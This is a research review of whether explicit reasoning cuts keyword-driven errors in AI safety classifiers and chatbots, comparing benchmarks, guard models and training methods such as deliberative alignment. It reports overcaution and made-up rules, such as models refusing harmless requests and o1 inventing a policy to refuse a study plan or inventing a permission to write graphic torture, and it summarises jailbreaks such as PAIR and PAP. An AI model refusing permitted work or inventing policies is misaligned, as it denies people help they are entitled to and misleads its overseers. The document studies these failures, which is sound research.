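# Whether explicit reasoning reduces keyword-driven errors in AI safety classification

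## What is a keyword-driven error, and how is it counted?

AI safety classification is the automatic sorting of text, usually a request to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply, into harmful and harmless. Companies that run large language models (the systems behind chatbots) use the results to block dangerous requests, filter replies and measure how safe a model is. These classifiers are well known to react sometimes to alarming words instead of to what a text means. Several research groups propose fixing this by having the system write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought or explicit reasoning, before it classifies the text. Researchers disagree on whether this helps, and if so why.

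Suppose a crude classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and flags any question that scores above 0.5. In its training examples "kill" nearly always came with violence, so that word has a weight of 0.8 and other words have weights near zero. The classifier flags "How do I kill a person?", but it also flags "How do I kill a Python process?", which programmers ask when they want to stop a running program written in the Python language. Both questions score about 0.8, so raising the threshold enough to allow the second would also allow the first. Modern classifiers are neural networks that take in context and word order, so they do better than this, but they still make milder versions of the mistake.

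The word "kill" in the programmer's question is a *surface cue*, a word, phrase or format that is associated with a label in the training data but doesn't determine whether the content is harmful. The question itself is a *lookalike*, a harmless request that shares words or form with harmful ones. A *keyword-driven error* is a wrong verdict based on a surface cue rather than on what the text means or asks for.

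Under that last definition, the keyword must cause the error, and a wrong verdict on a lookalike doesn't show that it did. A better test is to change the word and keep the meaning. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this for chatbots. Its program repeatedly deletes parts of a refused prompt until it finds the smallest fragment that still triggers a refusal. In the paper's example, a question about killing a Python process in the background is reduced to the single word "kill". The model answered the question once "kill" was replaced with "terminate". Across six widely used models, rewriting only such fragments cut needless refusals on existing benchmarks by 69% on average. Specific wording therefore causes many of these refusals, and the rest must come from other causes or from cues that the rewriting didn't remove.

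Surface cues can also produce misses. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested a Mistral model with safety instructions added to its prompt. The model refused to justify discrimination against non-binary and Romani people, but readily complied with equally harmful requests about trans and disabled people that differed only in the group named. Most of the literature concerns false alarms, but reducing them is of little use if the model then misses more harm.

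### Flagging a request and refusing it

A guard model labels a prompt or a response as harmful or harmless. It is separate from the chatbot and doesn't answer the user. In the usual set-up, which *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines formally, the guard receives a user's prompt and the chatbot's response and assigns three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

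Refusal needs its own label because a harmless response may or may not be a refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the Python question. A chatbot may explain how to stop the process, or it may decline, saying it can't assist with violence. Both responses are harmless, so a guard that only detects harm gives them the same label and misses the mistaken refusal. The paper's dataset has a similar case in which a user asks how to cut through the noise to find the truth and the chatbot declines, apparently because of the phrase "cut through". The correct labels are harmless request, harmless response and refusal.

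*Over-refusal* is a model's refusal of a request it should have answered. When an operator connects a guard to a chatbot, the guard's false alarms become over-refusals. Rao and colleagues connected guards to a chat model that, on its own, refused none of 250 harmless prompts written in the style of attacks. The system refused 16% of these prompts with one version of Aegis-Guard in front of the model, and 0.4% with the researchers' own guard, WildGuard.

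### Precision, recall, false positive rate and F1

Counting errors starts with four numbers. A guard can flag a harmful item (a true positive) or pass it (a false negative), and it can flag a harmless item (a false positive) or pass it (a true negative). The standard measures are ratios of these:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: TP / (TP + FP).
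- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the guard flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, 200 are harmful, 750 are ordinary harmless requests and 50 are lookalikes. Two guards classify every prompt.

| | Guard A | Guard B |
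|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged (TP) | 160 | 180 |
| Harmful, passed (FN) | 40 | 20 |
| Ordinary harmless, flagged | 10 | 0 |
| Lookalikes, flagged | 30 | 40 |
| All harmless, flagged (FP) | 40 | 40 |
| All harmless, passed (TN) | 760 | 760 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| FPR | 5% | 5% |
| Share of lookalikes flagged | 60% | 80% |

Guard B's F1 is six points higher than guard A's, so a paper would report it as the better guard. But guard B makes more keyword-driven errors, flagging four in five lookalikes while guard A flags three in five. This difference is also hard to see in the overall FPR, because lookalikes are a small share of the harmless items. It shows up only when errors on lookalikes are counted separately.

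This matters because F1 on the harmful class is still the field's main metric. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, October 2026) compared about thirty guards on prompts using only that metric.

F1 also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items. Its formula leaves out true negatives, so a guard gets no credit for the harmless items it lets through, and false alarms can barely lower the score on a test with few harmless items. Real traffic is mostly harmless. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's moderation service, found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts. At that rate, a self-harm detector with guard A's recall of 80% and FPR of 5% would catch 32 of the 40 real cases in 100,000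 prompts and raise about 5,000 false alarms, or roughly 156 for every case caught.

Operators therefore want a much lower FPR, which they can get by setting a stricter threshold for flagging. Most guards can produce a score, and the threshold an operator chooses is the guard's *operating point*. It determines both FPR and recall, and a stricter threshold lowers both. Two guards can be compared fairly by holding their FPR at the same small value, say 1%, and comparing their recall. Na (2026) argues in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that recall at a low FPR, rather than F1 at a default threshold, is what matters in production.

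### The test sets, and which of them contain lookalikes

XSTest is the best-known collection of safe questions that look unsafe. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 of these by hand, 25 in each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings (a can of coke), figures of speech (killing time), a harmless target (gutting a fish) or a harmless setting (building a weapon in the game Minecraft). Others ask for definitions, historical facts, or private details of fictional characters. They also wrote 200 unsafe questions, each made by the smallest edit that turns a safe question into a clearly unsafe one, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The unsafe questions are meant to catch a model that does well on the safe ones only because it answers everything.

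The authors say that failing on a type of prompt demonstrates a specific weakness, but doing well does not necessarily show a general strength. The test has also become less informative with age. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 the open model Llama-3-70b could answer nearly all 250 safe questions properly.

OR-Bench is their larger and harder replacement. They had one language model write harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrite each into five that sound harmful but are not. Three other models then judged the results, and prompts that a majority found safe were kept. This produced 80,000 prompts labelled safe, plus about 1,000 hard ones that at least three leading models had refused, and 600 toxic prompts. Some of the automatic labels are wrong. Zhou and colleagues found many unsafe prompts among those labelled safe, and Cui and colleagues put the share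 at about 1.8%, assuming that a tenth of the prompts were toxic before filtering. At that rate, 1,440 of the 80,000 prompts are unsafe, which is more than the hard subset holds. Mislabelled prompts are probably concentrated in the hard subset, because it consists of prompts that good models refused, so some of the "over-refusals" on it are likely to be correct refusals.

The other sets test guards more than chatbots. WildGuardTest, from Rao and colleagues, has 946 harmless and 810 harmful prompts. Its directly worded harmless prompts are either lookalikes modelled on XSTest's ten types or questions on sensitive but safe topics. The rest of its harmless prompts are innocent requests written with the tricks people use to get around safety rules. Three annotators labelled each item, with only moderate agreement on prompt harm (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance),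 so a guard's "error" is sometimes a reasonable disagreement with the label.

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collects real user queries to an open-source chatbot. Markov and colleagues released the OpenAI Moderation set, which contains passages from web pages and language models. Neither dataset was designed around lookalikes, though some will occur by chance. Papers on guard models usually add AegisSafetyTest, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts. The last two contain no harmless items.

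The counts below come from Röttger, Cui, Rao and their colleagues. The last column, calculated from these counts, gives the F1 score of a guard that flags every prompt.

| Test set | Harmless / harmful prompts | Lookalikes by design | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 / 200 | All harmless prompts | 61.5 |
| OR-Bench, hard and toxic subsets | about 1,000 / 600 | All harmless prompts | about 55 |
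| WildGuardTest | 946 / 810 | Yes, in words or in form | 63.1 |
| ToxicChat | 2,491 / 362 | No | 22.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,158 / 522 | No | 47.4 |
| AegisSafetyTest | 126 / 233 | No | 78.7 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0 / 100 | No harmless prompts | 100 |
| HarmBench prompts | 0 / 239 | No harmless prompts | 100 |

On AegisSafetyTest, a classifier that flags everything scores higher than the 74.1 that Rao and colleagues report for Llama Guard, an early and widely used guard from Meta. The same problem affects averages across test sets. *WildGuard*'s headline figure for prompts is an unweighted mean over five public sets, two of which cannot measure false alarms. Liu and colleagues weight their six prompt sets by size, which nearly removes that problem but gives about 65% of the weight to ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, the sets without designed lookalikes. A better average under either scheme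 is therefore weak evidence about keyword-driven errors.

The name "XSTest" can also mislead. When guard papers list an XSTest score, they usually mean XSTest-Resp, which Rao and colleagues made by having a range of models answer XSTest's questions and asking people to label the answers. It has 368 harmless and 78 harmful responses (the running text of the paper swaps the two counts), with a similar set for detecting refusals. Because XSTest-Resp tests how well a guard judges answers, a guard could score very well on it and still flag the Python question when given that question alone as a prompt.

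Even on XSTest itself, the count depends on the method. Human annotators found that Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. A program that searched for refusal phrases counted 48.4% as refusals, while GPT-4 as judge counted 30.4% as full refusals and 5.6% as partial ones. The phrase search also makes keyword-driven errors. It counted an answer about a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began by saying sorry.

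### From identity terms to over-refusal

Keyword-driven errors predate chatbots. Röttger and colleagues call the mechanism *lexical overfitting*, meaning that a model relies too heavily on particular words. They trace it to skewed training data, citing work on text classifiers from 2018 onwards. Early examples came from classifiers of toxic comments. People who write abuse often name the group they are abusing, so group names appear far too often in abusive training examples, and the classifier learns to treat the name as a sign of abuse.

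OpenAI's moderation model had this fault. An early version confidently labeled the bare phrase "black women." as hateful. Markov and colleagues fixed this with training data, without using written reasoning. They took sentence templates that the model tended to label hateful, such as "[subject] is selfish", and filled the gap with either a real group, which makes a hateful sentence, or an object such as "black blanket", which makes a harmless one. After training on 69,000 such examples, the model's average area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds, rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on hateful content. Their explanation is that the contrast teaches the model that neither the insult nor the group is enough on its own to make a sentence hateful.

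Chat models then exposed many more people to the same fault. After developers trained them to refuse dangerous requests, they also began to refuse harmless ones. According to a November 2023 Hacker News thread, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to kill a Python process. Llama 2's 38% rate of full refusals dates from the same year. That rate fell to 14%, without any retraining, after its developers dropped the safety instructions they had shipped with it.

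Some of these refusals fit the keyword account less well than others. Llama 2 did worst on questions about harmless settings, fully refusing 24 of 25. Asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, it declined to advise on killing "whether in a video game or in real life". It had recognized the context and refused anyway. This looks more like a bad rule about games than a misreading of "kill", so reasoning would have to correct the rule.

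Later models refuse less, but often because they have become more permissive overall. On OR-Bench's hard subset, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo refused 57% of the safe prompts and the January 2024 version refused 13%, but the later version also refused only 62% of the toxic ones. Google's Gemini Pro became safer between versions 1.0 and 1.5, but its refusals of safe prompts rose from 10% to 88%. Across all 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89, meaning that most developers had reduced one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

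### Three remedies and three explanations

Explicit reasoning is supposed to help systems avoid keyword-driven errors, and three kinds of system use it. Some chat models are trained to reason over written safety rules before they answer, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment. Reasoning guards, such as GuardReasoner, are guard models that write a chain of thought before giving a label, while label-only guards give the label directly. A general model with no special training can also be prompted to judge a request step by step.

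If a reasoning system makes fewer mistakes on lookalikes, there are at least three possible reasons. First, it may understand harm better. Writing out what the user wants and who could get hurt may help the model recognize that the user wants to kill a computer process, not a person. Second, it may still match patterns but with finer cues, such as treating "kill" followed by a computing term as fine, or it may have become less likely to flag anything. Third, it may have seen more or better lookalikes in training, in which case a label-only system would have gained as much from the same examples.

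These make different predictions.

| Explanation | Altered wording | Rules absent from training | Strict thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better grasp of harm | Verdicts stay put when the words change and the meaning does not, and switch when a small edit changes the meaning | The gain carries over, since the model can apply a rule it has only just been given | At a fixed low FPR, recall rises |
| Better-tuned pattern matching | The gain shrinks on unfamiliar phrasing | The gain shrinks or vanishes | The gain fades once both systems run at the same FPR |
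| Better training data | The gain reaches as far as the examples do, and a label-only system trained on them shares it | A gain only where the examples resemble the new rule, again shared | Any gain in recall is shared |

The explanations can all be partly true, and there is no sharp line between using a very fine set of cues and understanding harm. Still, they differ enough for experiments to help tell them apart. XSTest alone can't do this, because a model tuned to its ten types would pass as easily as one that understood the questions. Guards could plausibly be tuned this way. WildGuard's training data, which includes lookalikes modelled on the same ten types, makes up 68% of the examples on which Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner.

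Differences in training data are the explanation that published comparisons most often fail to rule out, and they can change scores a lot. Islam and colleagues report results for versions of ARBITER, a reasoning guard, trained on different datasets. On ToxicChat, the version trained on WildGuard's data has an F1 of 68.0, and the version trained on ToxicChat's own examples has an F1 of 82.3. Both versions reason, and the 14-point gap from data alone is larger than most of the gains that papers attribute to reasoning.

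A *same-base comparison* rules this out by training one model on one dataset with and without reasoning and changing nothing else. Na complains that most papers on reasoning guards omit this experiment. Even this comparison can leave the cause of an improvement unclear. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, a much larger model, write the reasoning for each training example, so a guard trained on those texts also learns from a stronger model's account of why each label is correct. If that guard beats the same model trained only on labels, the improvement may come from the training texts rather than from the reasoning it writes for each new request.

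## Does training a model to reason over safety rules reduce needless refusals?

The best-known attempt to make a chatbot reason about safety is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used on its o-series models, starting with o1. These models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI trained them to work through its safety rules as they do so. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) reports that o1 resisted more attacks and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers directly.

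OpenAI blames two things for the mistakes of older models. The models have to respond instantly, without time to reason through borderline cases. They are also never shown the safety rules, which developers use to decide which example answers are good, so they have to infer the rules from many examples. Either problem could produce keyword-driven errors. For example, a model that was never shown the rule against helping with violence may learn to react to the word "kill" instead.

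### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. The safety training then goes as follows:

1. Take a prompt that falls in a known safety category, such as privacy or illicit behavior, and put OpenAI's written rules for that category in front of it.
2. Have the model write a chain of thought and an answer. With the rules in view, its reasoning refers to them.
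3. Have a second model, which also sees the rules, score the result, and throw out the poor ones.
4. Delete the rules from each remaining example, which leaves the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. Fine-tune the model on these.
5. Apply reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts without the rules, a reward model that can see the rules scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

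The deletion in step 4 trains the rules into the model. The starting model generates its reasoning and answer from the rules and the prompt together. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of the same reasoning and answer given the prompt alone. Because the reasoning refers to parts of the rules, the model has to learn some of their content to reproduce it. No person writes any of the reasoning or the answers.

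OpenAI illustrates the result with a request written in a simple letter-substitution cipher. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the text and finds that the user is asking about untraceable payments for a pornographic website and doesn't want to be found by the police. It compares this with the rule on illicit behavior and refuses. The encoded request contained no alarming words, so o1 caught harm through reasoning that a keyword filter would miss. The example doesn't show whether reasoning also clears harmless requests that do contain alarming words.

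### How much better was o1 than GPT-4o?

OpenAI (2024) gives figures for three o-series models and GPT-4o in the o1 system card, the safety report released with the model. An automated grader judged the answers. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | What the figure measures | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Harmless requests answered | 92.4 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 94.0 |
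| Standard refusal set | Harmless requests answered | 91 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Text with images | Harmless requests answered | 48 | not tested | not tested | 96 |
| Challenging refusal set | Safe outputs | 71.3 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 92 |
| Toxic WildChat conversations | Safe outputs | 94.5 | 97.1 | 95.7 | 98 |
| Text with images | Safe outputs | 99 | not tested | not tested | 96 |

XSTest bears most directly on keyword-driven errors, but it has only 250 safe questions, so its percentages represent small counts. GPT-4o failed to answer 19 of them, while the reasoning models o1, o1-mini and o1-preview failed on 15, 13 and 6. The four-question gap between GPT-4o and o1 could easily be chance. The gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview probably isn't, but o1 came later than o1-preview and failed on nine more questions, a larger difference than the one between o1 and GPT-4o.

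Models with no such training did about as well. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) also ran XSTest, counting partial refusals as failures. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.93, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.94, and GPT-4o with a chain of thought 0.92. A version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned for rational and moral preferences scored 0.96. (They put its gain over GPT-4o at 0.08, but their own scores differ by 0.04.) By late 2024, then, XSTest was too easy to show much about what reasoning adds.

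The clear gains were in avoiding harmful outputs. On OpenAI's challenging set, safe outputs rose from 71% for GPT-4o to 92% for o1. OpenAI also used StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that combines harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety training. The score for each request counts only the 10% of jailbreaks that work best, so a model can't score well by resisting only weak ones. OpenAI reports that the o1 models improved especially strongly on this test.

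Cui and colleagues found that most developers had reduced one kind of error, answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, only by accepting more of the other. The o1 models, however, refused many more harmful requests while answering about as many harmless ones as before. OpenAI calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning better on both counts. But o1 itself barely improved on harmless requests written to look harmful.

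Prompts that mix text and images are the exception. GPT-4o needlessly refused 52% of the harmless ones, while o1 refused 4% but produced slightly fewer safe outputs. The drop in refusals is huge, but GPT-4o was badly calibrated on these prompts, and ordinary retraining might also have fixed much of the problem.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning. Between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI added the chain of thought but also changed the model, the general training, the safety data and the access to written rules. The paper's introduction, reprinted in *LLMs之o3* (a Chinese commentary), mentions experiments on the separate training stages, in which fine-tuning gave the model a strong starting point and reinforcement learning refined its reasoning about safety. These experiments show how to train a model that reasons, but they don't show how it would behave without reasoning. To find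 out, OpenAI would need to compare versions of the same base model trained with and without reasoning, using the same rules to determine the reward.

### Reasoning can also go wrong

Reasoning gives a model new ways to reach a needless refusal. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a study plan to support an application to a Chinese university. In its chain of thought, the model recalls that institutions warn against cheating with AI, decides that writing the plan would be academic "doping", and concludes that it must refuse. OpenAI had no policy requiring this refusal. Nothing in the request looks dangerous, so this isn't a keyword-driven error. If the chain of thought accurately records how the model decided, its reasoning led to the refusal.

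OpenAI found such invented policies while looking for deception. It had a GPT-4o monitor read about 102,000 o1-preview responses, and the monitor flagged 91 (0.09%) in which the model made up a policy and withheld information because of it. The monitor wasn't built to count needless refusals, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often this happens.

The same fault can also cause a model to miss a harmful request. In *Don't Command, Cultivate*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked o1 for a graphic description of torture. According to the visible summary of its reasoning, the model checked OpenAI's policy and found that it allowed violence, graphic descriptions and self-harm. It then wrote much of the scene before the output was cut off. The model seems to have invented this permission, much as it had invented a prohibition in the study-plan case. At least some of the time, recalling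 learned rules correctly while reasoning is evidently harder for a model than reading them in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues also compared o1-preview with GPT-4o on 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, all written in the elaborate style of jailbreaks. o1-preview responded safely to 17 of the harmful prompts, compared with 13 for GPT-4o. It refused two of the harmless prompts, while GPT-4o refused none. That difference is well within chance for a sample this small, but it is a reason not to assume that o1-preview's good score on XSTest, where most of the danger signs are individual words, carries over to requests that look dangerous because of their form.

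Wang and colleagues suspect that more reasoning would reduce needless refusals. They describe a harmless prompt about a train malfunction for which o1 showed no reasoning, and they think o1 would probably have answered had it reasoned more. But the user saw only a notice that the content was blocked. That notice could have come from a separate filter, since OpenAI also runs moderation models alongside o1, and in that case more reasoning by o1 would have made no difference.

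Extra reasoning also has limits. OpenAI's *Trading inference time compute for adversarial robustness* tested whether attacks fail more often when a model reasons for longer. One automated attack on StrongREJECT did not. Some of the benchmark's requests ask for information that is acceptable in certain circumstances, and the attacker could find a context in which the rules permitted an answer. Whether a model should answer harmless requests that look harmful often depends on context too. If the request leaves out who is asking and why, the model can't find out by reasoning for longer.

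### The rule itself may be the problem

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and their coauthors at OpenAI, gives an example of what was still wrong with o3, a successor to o1 that also had deliberative alignment. Two prompts ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One reads like an engineering calculation, and o3 answered it in full. The other begins by asking how to light the material, and o3 refused, reasoning that the policy on weapons prohibited an answer.

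The researchers describe the second prompt as slightly more explicitly malicious, but neither prompt states a purpose. A model that assesses harm well should treat them alike, since the information and its possible uses are the same. o3's chain of thought instead seems to have started from the impression each wording gave and then justified it. This is only one pair, chosen to make a point, and it shows an unsafe answer more than a needless refusal, because OpenAI regards the full answer as the mistake.

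Some needless refusals result from the rules themselves. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on illicit behavior, a model had to refuse any prompt that sought advice on wrongdoing or "too closely resembled" a request for it. That wording covers many harmless requests, so a model could understand one, apply the policy correctly and still refuse. Llama 2 may have refused the Call of Duty question for a similar reason. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI rewrote the policy for GPT-5 so that the decision depends on whether an answer would make harm materially easier. For instance, the model can now give a general overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions.

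OpenAI also changed what it rewards. Deliberative alignment taught the model to decide whether to comply or refuse, and rewarded it for getting that decision right. The newer method, safe-completion training, keeps the reasoning and the rules but scores the answer itself:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer earns no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal of a harmless question earns very little, because it is perfectly safe but almost useless. The incentive against needless refusals is imperfect, because a refusal that offers good alternatives can still get a high helpfulness score.

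To test the change, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, with one using the old method and the other the new. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the new version was safer where the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe elsewhere. Its safe answers to clearly harmless prompts were also slightly but significantly more helpful on average. The researchers report average helpfulness and not a refusal rate, so some of that gain may come from better answers instead of fewer refusals.

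Both versions reason before they answer, so the difference between them can't be due to whether they reason. The goals a model learns to pursue in its reasoning also affect the result, which makes it even harder to attribute o1's scores to the chain of thought.

### Do long rules draw attention to the wrong words?

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) tested the approach on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Jin, Wu and colleagues suspected that long lists of rules would backfire. In their example, an instructor wants students to attack a simple website set up for the class. A model with a rule against helping with cyberattacks would probably refuse, although the exercise is harmless. They argue that rules are like statutes, and that judges also rely on precedents that show how a statute applies to particular facts.

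They wrote detailed rules covering twelve categories of harm and gave them to three models: the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, which aren't reasoning models, and Deepthought-8B, which is. (The numbers give their size in billions of parameters.) The models answered each request in three conditions:

- with the request alone;
- with the full rules, plus an instruction to reason through the relevant ones, cite them, decide whether to comply, and then answer;
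- with a short instruction to consider social norms and the law, plus example cases.

With the full rules in the prompt, all three models became significantly less helpful on XSTest's safe questions. Jin and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that the rules made the models focus too much on words that could describe something harmful, such as "eliminate" in a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company. If so, explicit reasoning made a keyword-driven error more likely. One could test this explanation by replacing "eliminate" with "cut" and seeing whether the refusal disappears, as Zhou and colleagues did with "kill".

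The effect on harmful requests is more surprising. The table shows the percentage of StrongREJECT requests on which two jailbreaks, PAIR and PAP, succeeded, so lower is better. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps revising the request until it works. PAP rewrites the request to be persuasive, here by misrepresenting its purpose.

| Model | Jailbreak | Request alone | Full rules | Short instruction and cases |
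|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 44.4 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | PAP | 19.4 | 62.3 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | PAIR | 33.6 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | PAP | 39.3 | 51.1 | 38.8 |
| Deepthought-8B | PAIR | 84.0 | 55.8 | 48.4 |
| Deepthought-8B | PAP | 48.7 | 26.9 | 19.8 |

The two Llama models became less helpful with harmless questions and easier to trick into answering harmful ones. Extra caution can't explain both changes, because a more cautious model would have refused more harmful questions too. Jin and colleagues think that a long list makes a model focus on the listed dangers and overlook others. But the short instruction with cases also made the Llama models easier to attack in three of the four comparisons, so the list can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a model without practice at reasoning can reason its way to a wrong answer whatever its instructions.

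Deepthought, which does have that practice, became much harder to attack but less helpful on XSTest. For this model, the rules seem to trade one kind of error for another, a trade-off OpenAI claimed to have avoided.

### Training on refusals, rules or cases

In deliberative alignment, OpenAI removes the rules from the prompt and trains on what is left, so putting rules in a prompt isn't the same method. Jin and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Deepthought-8B. They took 500 harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and made three versions of the training answers: bare refusals, reasoning over the detailed rules for the relevant category, and reasoning based on the short instruction and cases. The models received no extra instructions when tested.

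Training on bare refusals significantly reduced helpfulness on XSTest. Training on cases reduced it less than training on bare refusals or rules did. Training on cases also made both models harder to jailbreak than training on rules did, although for Deepthought the difference under PAIR was small, with success rates of 79% for cases and 80% for rules. Bare refusals protected Deepthought from PAIR by far the best, with a success rate of 51%.

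This is close to a same-base comparison, since the requests stay the same and only some of the training answers include reasoning. Its serious flaw is that every training request is harmful. A model trained on 500 requests followed by 500 identical refusals can do perfectly in training by refusing everything, so it's no surprise that it starts to refuse harmless questions. Normal safety training would mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. If the bare-refusal version had included a few hundred harmless requests that look harmful, with proper answers, it might have done as well as the versions with reasoning, or better. The experiment shows that reasoning limits the damage from one-sided data, but not whether it helps when the data is balanced.

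Even with cases, fine-tuning made needless refusals more common than in the original models. When the researchers looked at the training examples, they found that some contained refusals without any reasoning, and others contained faulty reasoning that ended in compliance with a harmful request. They then developed CADA (case-augmented deliberative alignment), which uses reinforcement learning instead. For each harmful request, the model writes its own reasoning and answer, and receives a reward of:

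- −1 if it complies;
- 0 if it refuses without giving any reasoning;
- 1 if it refuses after some reasoning.

A further penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its original behavior. The researchers compared CADA with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, in this case the case-based output to a bare refusal. The table shows the percentage of XSTest questions answered and, for comparison, PAIR's success rate on StrongREJECT.

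| Training | Llama-3-8B: XSTest answered | Llama-3-8B: PAIR success | Deepthought-8B: XSTest answered | Deepthought-8B: PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 44.4 | 88.8 | 84.0 |
| Fine-tuning on cases | 85.2 | 30.5 | 86.6 | 78.6 |
| DPO on cases | 88.8 | 37.8 | 90.8 | 81.1 |
| CADA | 89.1 | 20.4 | 91.2 | 76.2 |

CADA has the best result in every column, and scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. It looks like a good safety method, particularly for Llama, but it reduces needless refusals only modestly. The gains of 1.1 and 2.4 percentage points amount to about three and six questions out of 250.

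It is also odd that needless refusals fell, because CADA trains only on harmful requests and never rewards the model for answering. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning either. The researchers found that reasoning which led to a refusal was generally reasonable, so they gave all such reasoning full marks. They credit the improvement to the penalty on drift and the higher reward for reasoning. But DPO achieved most of the same gain on XSTest by pushing the model away from the sentence "I cannot comply with the request". Making a stock refusal less likely may therefore reduce needless refusals by itself, whether or not the model understands requests any better. Testing a version that penalized bare refusals and rewarded short, specific ones without reasoning would help distinguish between these explanations.

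The study also doesn't establish that cases work better than rules in deliberative alignment as OpenAI practices it. The version with rules received only fine-tuning on 500 examples, while the version with cases also received reinforcement learning, the second half of OpenAI's procedure.

### Why results differ between models

The starting model seems to matter a great deal. OpenAI began with a strong reasoning model and had it generate its own training examples, but researchers working with small open models often have to get the reasoning from elsewhere. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses a stronger reasoning model to teach a weaker student model, and finds that larger teachers give safer answers on the training prompts. It traces the unsafe behavior that remains after training to the student's original model. Needless refusals could plausibly persist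 in the same way, if the student learns to write like a careful reasoner while its old reactions to certain words still influence the verdict.

Models also differ in how they access the rules. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) agrees with Jin and colleagues that writing safety rules directly into the training data doesn't help, and instead lets the model decide when to look up outside guidelines. During reinforcement learning, the model became biased toward looking up the rules, so the researchers adjusted the training signal to counteract this. With that correction, they report a better balance between safety and usefulness than the methods they compared it with. The bias they had to correct is consistent with the result for rules in the prompt. A model that checks every request against a list of dangers has more opportunities to mistake a harmless request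 for a dangerous one.

The studies also graded answers differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI used its own automated grader, and Wang and colleagues read the answers themselves. Most of this work relies on XSTest to measure over-refusal, as do two May 2026 methods for making reasoning models safer, *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* and *Self-ReSET*. When the original model already answers 88% to 92% of the 250 questions, only 20 to 30 are left to improve on, so a handful of borderline judgments can decide whether a method appears to help or hurt.

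## Do general models judge harm better when told to think step by step?

A chatbot like o1 reasons about whether to answer its own user. General models can also judge text from elsewhere, such as requests to another chatbot or its replies. A developer writes a prompt that describes the task, defines what counts as unsafe, includes the text and asks for a verdict. This takes no extra training, so anyone with access to a strong model can set up a safety judge within minutes.

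The prompt can tell the model to think step by step before giving a verdict, or it can ask for the verdict alone. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, told their judges to reply only "YES-UNSAFE" or "NO-SAFE" and not to explain.

Alloula and colleagues divide judging into two steps, first working out which kind of harm the text touches on and how severe it is, and then applying the policy. Under their policy, the statement that women have historically faced discrimination falls under violence and hate but is safe because it is neutral information. A judge that reacts only to the topic would flag it. In principle, written reasoning could help with either step.

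*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers use such judges to score benchmarks, search automatically for prompts that make a model misbehave, and screen live traffic. Judges also label and filter training data. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the harmfulness of answers and Claude Opus 4.8 filters training examples. A false alarm in training data can teach another model the same mistake, rather than just blocking one user as it would in live screening.

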